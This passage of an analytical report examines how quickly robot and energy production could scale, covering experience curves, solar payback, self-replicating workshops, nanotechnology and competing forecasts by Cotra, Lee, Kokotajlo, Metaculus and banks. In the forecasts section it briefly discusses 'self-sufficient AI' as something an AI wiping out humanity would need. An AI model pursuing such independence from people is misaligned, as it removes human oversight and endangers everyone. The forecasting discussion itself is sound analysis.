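If the doublings speed up, the first three would take more than half of the time needed to go from a million robots to about 4 billion. Without that acceleration, the same rise would take 12 years. When robots become common therefore depends much more on the speed of the early doublings than on the speed industry eventually reaches.

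The pattern cannot continue. If the first doubling takes *T* years and the doubling time halves after every *m* doublings, all the doublings together take

*mT* (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*mT*.

In the example, the formula gives an infinite number of robots after six years, so something must stop the acceleration before then.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the final limit. The Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and 5% of that could power 10¹⁴ robots using 100 watts each, like a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoids ever built when they wrote. Extrapolating the experience curve over that increase cuts a one-year doubling time to a few days if costs halve every five doublings of cumulative production, and to a few hours if they halve every three. If costs halve with every doubling, the doubling time falls to less than a second, which no factory could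 achieve.

This calculation probably starts from the wrong number, because the one-year doubling time describes a whole industrial economy, including its mines and power stations, that is already large. The world now uses about 18 trillion watts, so 5% of sunlight would allow a 560-fold increase, or about nine doublings. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it falls to about six weeks instead of a few hours. Davidson and Hadshar warn that their calculation leaves out factories and infrastructure, which may improve more slowly than robots.

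Construction delays would also slow the acceleration. Without them, the next doubling after the 12 in the table should take 23 days. If six months pass between committing materials and getting a working machine, the formula for construction lags gives a doubling time of three months.

Superintelligence might improve on the human experience curve. In a discussion of the note, one participant guessed that it would learn ten times as much from each robot. That would be a one-time gain equal to a little over three doublings of cumulative production, after which costs would fall at the usual rate. Another participant expected a lasting increase in that rate, because an engineer who understands physics can build a sound rope bridge on the first try, while people without that knowledge might need a thousand tries. Neither had data, since every experience curve on record comes from human industry.

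### How quickly a power supply could copy itself

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as its construction used. It limits growth even if everything else is free. If a fleet of solar panels puts all its output into making more panels, and the payback time is *T*, then

growth rate ≤ 1/*T*, doubling time ≥ 0.693 *T*.

Binder calculates that today's solar technology has a payback time of 1.57 years, so an economy that ran on it could not double in less than 13 months. Machine tools could replace themselves in 29 days, so electricity is the tightest constraint on a solar-powered economy.

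Much of that payback time comes from building panels to last about 25 years outdoors, although fast growth favours flimsier equipment. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film that machines roll out over the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes 4.08 million joules to make and delivers 40 watts on average over day and night, so it repays its energy in

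4,080,000 / 40 = 102,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours.

Adding batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line raises the payback time to 10.4 days. Better manufacturing could cut this to 3.4 days at best, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making each material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice this minimum.

Factories take energy to build too. A cell for smelting aluminium embodies 2.6 trillion joules, and the metal it makes in a year embodies 62 trillion, so the cell has to run for 16 days before its output matches the energy in its construction. As with robot factories, faster growth makes this burden heavier. After adding up 36 such processes, Binder gets a payback time in days of

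*T* = 10.4 + 154 *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate per day. Setting *g* equal to 1/*T* gives 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panels, batteries and power line | 7 days |
| Also the factories that make them | 13 days |
| Also the time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |
| Factories as capital-intensive as today's, without those delays | 32 days |

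The energy needed per kilogram of material is well documented, and the rest of the table follows from the design by arithmetic. The design is less certain. Nobody makes these perovskite cells on a large scale, and the battery's catalyst must last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. Binder also relied on the AI model Claude to estimate the factories' weight and construction time. But the energy needed is spread over many components, so an error in one would not change the result much.

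More importantly, the calculation covers only energy. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, but thinks making robots, vehicles and chips might, because they need longer supply chains. Two weeks is therefore a lower bound on the economy's doubling time, which could be much longer.

Growth at that speed would also end quickly. Covering all the world's land with these panels would yield about 6,000 trillion watts, about 330 times what people use now. At one doubling every 16 days, growing from current use to that limit would take about four and a half months. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the perovskite contains, would run short after two or three doublings, though seawater could supply iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

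### Smaller machines

Another way to speed up copying is to shrink the machines. Machines *N* times smaller generally work about *N* times faster, because their tools move at the same speed but have less far to go. Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) applies this to the "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre across that holds a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools at a fifth of normal size.

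He first estimates from the price of machine tools that one machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in a workshop. A professional machinist whom he asked agreed. The Autofac's tools are five times smaller, it works four times as many hours, and he allows twice the time because its robot is clumsier than a person:

1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

Smaller machines also make smaller products. Parts a fifth as long weigh 1/125 as much, so each small machine produces less metal per day than a full-sized one, though five times as much relative to its own weight. Carl Feynman proposes letting the small machines multiply first and having them build larger ones only at the end.

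Some processes do not shrink well. Small machines need proportionally larger electric motors. Small ovens lose heat faster because they have more surface relative to their volume. For the same reason, one guess is that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, which is enough steel for about 100 Autofacs.

The Autofac also cannot make its own electronics. Each copy needs a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, which contains the electronics and everything else that is not steel. At one doubling every five weeks, a single Autofac would have a billion descendants in about three years, and people elsewhere would have to supply a starter pack for each one. One commenter objected that making the packs is most of the difficult work, even though they are a small part of the weight. This objection is serious because the five-week doubling time covers only shaping and assembling steel.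 If chip factories could double their output only once a year, the number of Autofacs would soon grow no faster than that.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the idea of shrinking workshops to a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman proposed machine shops that would build ever smaller machine shops until they could handle individual atoms.

### Molecular machines and slow experiments

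Nanotechnology here means molecular machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) attributes this idea to K. Eric Drexler and notes that other scientists used the word for ordinary chemistry or chipmaking. Davidson and Hadshar describe nanotechnology as the third stage of an industrial explosion, after AI-directed workers and robot factories. Smaller objects have more surface area for their mass, so they can take in material faster. Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

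Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and scientists disagree about whether one is possible. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers and rest on well-established physics. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes an attempt by Freitas and Merkle, begun in the early 2000s, to work out how to build an assembler. It warns that the obstacles at the molecular scale may be insurmountable in practice.

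Even working nanotechnology would need energy. Binder calculates that if the machines had to store power overnight and send it across a country, they would still take weeks to double in number. If they did everything locally, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. These estimates cover only physical limits, not whether anyone could design the machines.

The strongest reason to doubt Cotra's date is that new physical technology, such as a new production line, needs successive trials however clever the designer is. A new mechanical prototype typically takes one to two months. If each round takes six weeks, a year or two allows only 9 to 17 rounds, even if a laboratory tests many designs at once. Davidson and Hadshar accept that progress in some technologies may not speed up until the industrial explosion provides more experimental equipment.

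A better designer would need fewer rounds of testing, and experiments on molecules could be much quicker than experiments on machines, but calculation alone can't replace experiments. Epoch AI mentions that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Superintelligence would presumably have shortened that wait, but Epoch AI finds that hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much it would speed up any particular technology, so "a year or two" for nanotechnology is still a guess.

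## Forecasts and the disagreements behind them

Some forecasters give dates and probabilities for robots without building a model. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee made the most informative pair of these forecasts, because they forecast the same milestone, counted from the same day, and then argued about why their forecasts differ.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's milestone is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems whose factories, mines, chip plants and robots can keep growing without physical or mental work from people. If a plague killed everyone, the systems would keep their power stations running, repair whatever broke, and expand by mining quartz and turning it into more chips. She cares about this milestone because an AI that wiped out humanity would seem to need self-sufficiency.

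In Cotra and Lee, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's 50% over 10 years would be about 7% a year (ln 2 / 10), and Lee's 10% over 20 years would be about 0.5% a year (−ln(0.9) / 20). Over the next decade, then, she puts the yearly chance at least 13 times as high as he does.

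Little of this gap comes from disagreement about when AI will be clever enough. Cotra recalls Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if the necessary cognitive abilities existed within 10 years. If they did, his median forecast would leave another 40 years for everything else, whereas Cotra expects the whole process to finish within 10 years.

They differ partly because they disagree about whether bad control or bad bodies hold humanoids back. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain find that robots already navigate commercially, delivering food and moving goods around warehouses, but aren't yet deployed for most industrial and household tasks. This finding fits both views, because better hands and better control would both help robots handle objects.

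Cotra and Lee also disagree about the last few per cent of physical work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take it over, while Lee expects companies to keep hiring people to do it. The economy Lee expects would be a robot economy for most purposes, but it would never be self-sufficient.

Cotra's forecast also includes a route without humanoids, in which a superintelligence in a data centre could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find something eventually, but that a new kind of technology might take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Similarly, a hand made of steel and plastic may never heal after a cut.

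The second route raises Cotra's probability but doesn't indicate how common robots will be. Lee's median doesn't indicate this either, because he allows only 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million robots or more.

They disagree less about a weaker milestone, in which people are still needed but only for physical work. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society of workers wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively. He puts the number of workers at tens of millions, which is also Cotra's guess for how many people today's AI systems depend on. She would like somebody to track how that number shrinks.

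### What each would count as evidence

Cotra and Lee name several of the same things to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see graphs of the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids made. She also wants to know whether a good hand is beyond current knowledge or merely unprofitable, and whether somebody could build one for $100 million. She would move her forecasts later if general-purpose robot control stagnated. Lee would also watch the number of robots and their capabilities, but particularly their cost and how easy they are to repair.

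Cotra and Lee would disagree about what it meant if factories, mines and power plants automated quickly with fixed arms and driverless vehicles while humanoids stayed rare. Cotra would count this as progress, since she wants to see automation take over more of AI's supply chain by whatever means. Lee would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role. He sees humanoids as an early warning sign, and if they were replacing a growing share of the workforce, he could imagine them reaching 100% after a decade or so.

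The evidence from 2026 is mixed on both tests. Humanoid shipments are growing fast and robot control has clearly not stagnated, but industrial arms are spreading slowly and factories are still only trying out humanoids. A boom in robot guides at theme parks would satisfy Lee's count of robots, but he would learn little from it about repair costs in a factory.

### The robot build-up in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed the robots in it with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that September. By her summary, he expects a robot economy "in months" once superintelligences start working on robotics.

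Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AIs would learn to control robot bodies extremely fast, and that making enough bodies would be harder. He expects a company with superintelligence to buy car factories or partner with their owners. It would build mining and construction robots, vehicles and machine tools as well as humanoids, and at first it would pay millions of people to work under the AI's direction.

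For the pace, he points to the computing power that companies use to train AI, which has grown about threefold a year in peacetime under ordinary managers. A wartime effort run by superintelligence should be much faster, he argues. The comparison offers less support than he needs. At threefold growth, going from 16,000 humanoids a year to a billion would take

ln(62,500) / ln 3 ≈ 10 years,

and humanoid production has recently been growing faster than that anyway. So nearly all of the speed in "months" has to come from the superintelligence, for which there is no record. He also offers an upper bound, since grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and water, but this has the same weakness as the comparison with fruit flies.

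Since publication, Kokotajlo has moved his median date for powerful AI from 2027 to 2029. Rodriguez attaches the new date to superintelligence in one passage and to AGI in another. Kokotajlo made the change because of an improved forecasting model and two METR studies, one of which found that AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down. These reasons all concern when powerful AI arrives, so the revision delays the start of the robot build-up but does not slow the build-up itself.

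### Questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that publishes the combined forecasts of volunteers and some professionals on precisely worded questions. Denain and Rivière launched a series of robotics questions there in April 2026, alongside their study of production. The table gives the estimates as of mid-October, from *Questions by exmateriae*, the Metaculus page of Rivière's questions.

| Question | Combined estimate | Forecasters |
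|---|---|---|
| When can commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When can they build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 |
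| Will any armed force deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 |

The dates are for when robots will be able to do the tasks, so they cover the control delay but not the number of robots. The house question is the hardest to reconcile with Lee's forecast. A robot that can build a house unaided would be close to his working prototype. If it arrives in 2032, his estimate of 10 to 20 years implies 100 million robots or more between 2042 and 2052. To keep his median of 50 years for self-sufficiency, he would have to expect the prototype much later or think that the last 1% of tasks would take decades more.

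The question on ground vehicles comes closest in the series to forecasting production growth. According to a comment listed with it, Ukraine alone used 15,000 such vehicles in 2025 and expected 30,000 in 2026. To get from 30,000 to a million by 2030, the number would have to grow 2.4-fold a year, or somewhat less if Russia's vehicles are included. Forecasters give this only a one-in-four chance, even though American tank production grew faster in the Second World War and a war is already creating demand for the vehicles. Metaculus' *Will any national military or state-affiliated armed forces deploy at least 5,000* mentions a more basic obstacle for four-legged robots, which is that they struggle in mud.

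In October 2025, 53 forecasters on an older Metaculus question gave August 2032 as their median date for a reliable, general household robot, with the middle half of forecasts running from 2029 to 2038 (Metaculus (2024)). The same page gives July 2041 for a robot that can change a nappy. A reliable, general household robot could presumably do that, so the nine-year gap probably reflects either how the questions define success or parents' reluctance to let a robot try.

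These estimates come from few people and are not independent of the other evidence. Rivière wrote the questions and co-wrote the production study, and the reasons listed under the questions include announcements from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind. Agreement between Metaculus and those sources is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

### Robot makers and banks

Elon Musk stands to gain from high expectations for Tesla's robot. The company planned 5,000 Optimus robots for 2025 and at least 50,000 for 2026. Sacra's investor research piece *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* counts a little over 1,000 in Tesla's factories. Even if that generous count is right, Tesla missed its first target by a wide margin and will miss the second by far more.

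Metaculus forecasters may have been too sceptical about Tesla's humanoid robots, even if Musk's targets are far too high. In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus (2024) gave Tesla a 10% chance of making 1,000 identical humanoids before 2028. Tesla has since opened its production line at Fremont. To reach 1,000, it now needs to make about 17 robots a week until the end of 2027, less than a thousandth of the 20,000 a week that Musk wants by then.

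Banks have less at stake in any one company, but they earn fees from share sales and from clients who trade on their research. Bank of America's forecast for 2025 was nearly right, but its 2026 forecast of 90,000 humanoids, reported by Fortune (2026), will probably prove far too high, even though shipments have grown very quickly. Counterpoint's figures for the first three quarters add up to about 38,000, so reaching 90,000 would take about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times the third quarter's total.

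An older forecast by the bank Macquarie is outdated in a different way. *Are we turning a corner on the humanoid robot age?* names four prototypes as the early leaders: Tesla's Optimus, Honda's ASIMO, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Xiaomi's CyberOne. None comes from the companies that now ship the most humanoids, such as AgiBot and Unitree. It is too early to judge Macquarie's timing, which has factories adopting humanoids until the mid-2030s and households following from the late 2030s.

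Bank of America also projects that 1.2 million humanoids a year will ship by 2030. If shipments grew steadily from its figure of 90,000, the total over the five years would be about 2.4 million, which is small compared with the amount of work robots could do. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a set of American employment forecasts, Rivière notes that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. If each robot covered three shifts, replacing those workers in a single occupation in one country would take 2.3 million robots, nearly the whole world's output for those five years.

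### Which forecasts conflict

| Forecaster | Starting condition | Milestone | Time allowed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Today | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Automation of software and physical work in parallel, much smarter AI |
| Lee | Today | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 | Record of driverless cars and delivery robots |
| Lee | Prototype with a human's physical abilities | 100 million to a billion robots | 10–20 years | The same |
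| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez | Superintelligence | Robot economy | Months | Converted car factories, AI direction |
| Binder | Human-level AI | Tens of millions of robots | A few years | Input-output model |
| Denain and Rivière | Robots able to do most manual tasks | 5–10 million humanoids a year | 3 years | Factories and parts |
| Metaculus | Today | Robot that builds a small house | To August 2032 | 16 forecasters |
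| Metaculus | October 2025 | 3.5 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks | To the end of 2030 | 23 forecasters |
| Bank of America, in Fortune | Early 2026 | 1.2 million humanoids a year | To 2030 | Bank's market projection |
| Macquarie | Time of writing | Humanoids start to enter homes | To the late 2030s | Bank's market projection |
| Musk | Today | 20,000 Optimus robots a week | To the end of 2027 | Company target |

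Cotra and Lee directly contradict each other, and so do the forecasts for homes. The median forecast in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) is about 3.5 million sold for domestic tasks before 2031. That is more than the 2.4 million humanoids of every kind implied by Bank of America's projection, while Macquarie expects hardly any in homes by then. The Metaculus median had fallen from 4.7 million in November 2024, when 17 people had answered and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 1.6 to 11.3 million (Metaculus). Extending the 2022–2025 growth trend would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure that Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than their extrapolations for other robots.

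Other pairs of forecasts only seem to conflict. Binder's sounds much faster than Bank of America's, but it counts from the arrival of human-level AI. In an April and May survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert dates AGI to 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition of AGI covers only mainly non-physical occupations, so that date is a reasonable starting point for Binder's forecast. If his "a few years" means five, his tens of millions of robots would arrive around 2055 using the panel's date and around 2034 using Kokotajlo's. Someone using the panel's date could accept Binder's model and still expect fewer robots in 2040 than the bank does.

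Kokotajlo and the production study also start from different assumptions, so slow growth under ordinary managers would not refute him. His forecast of "months" conflicts with the records of factory construction if it refers to a large number of robots, but it is easier to defend if it refers to the first robots from converted plants.

Lee and Binder would disagree even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow. Lee could still argue that robots need better bodies and a decade or two of manufacturing, and that people would have to be on site for the remaining tasks.

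### What expert judgement can add

Experts can estimate probabilities that input-output tables don't contain, such as the chance that somebody invents a good robot hand, that voters rebel, or that investors hesitate for three years. Repeated surveys can show when those estimates change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the institute's panel works. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. Those explanations may be more useful than the median forecasts because readers can check the reasoning.

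Even careful surveys are easy to misread. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the panel, a reader objected to how the institute had reported a figure of 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say later that the world most resembled that scenario, which is different from giving the scenario a 23% chance. The institute corrected its report.

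Past experts were mostly too hopeful about robots doing useful work. In 2016, a panel for a long-running Stanford study saw signs that the slow growth of home robots would speed up within fifteen years, partly because phone-chip makers were selling small, powerful processors (AI100's *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*). The processors became available, but most wheeled robots sold today are still vacuum cleaners. Nearly all the experts Pew Research Center surveyed about the decade to 2025 expected AI and robotics to advance hugely. AI did, but robots entered few new kinds of work. Brooks attributes such errors to the difference between satisfying a few dozen customers and reaching a large market, which he considers orders of magnitude harder.

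Sceptics have done badly at forecasting investment and prices. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* admits to being right about the product but wrong about the capital. Investment in humanoids roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, though State of AI still doubts that customers will keep the machines after a trial. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 42% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus). By July 2026 they had raised this to 74%, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*. Between June and October 2026, they also moved their date for a robot that can build a computer forward by six months from August 2030, the date given in Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

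Few forecasters make such checks easy, but Brooks (2026) does. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he grades dated predictions he made eight years earlier and lists developments he missed. Grading the robot forecasts would take more than counting shipments, because a forecast can get the number shipped right while most of the robots do little useful work.
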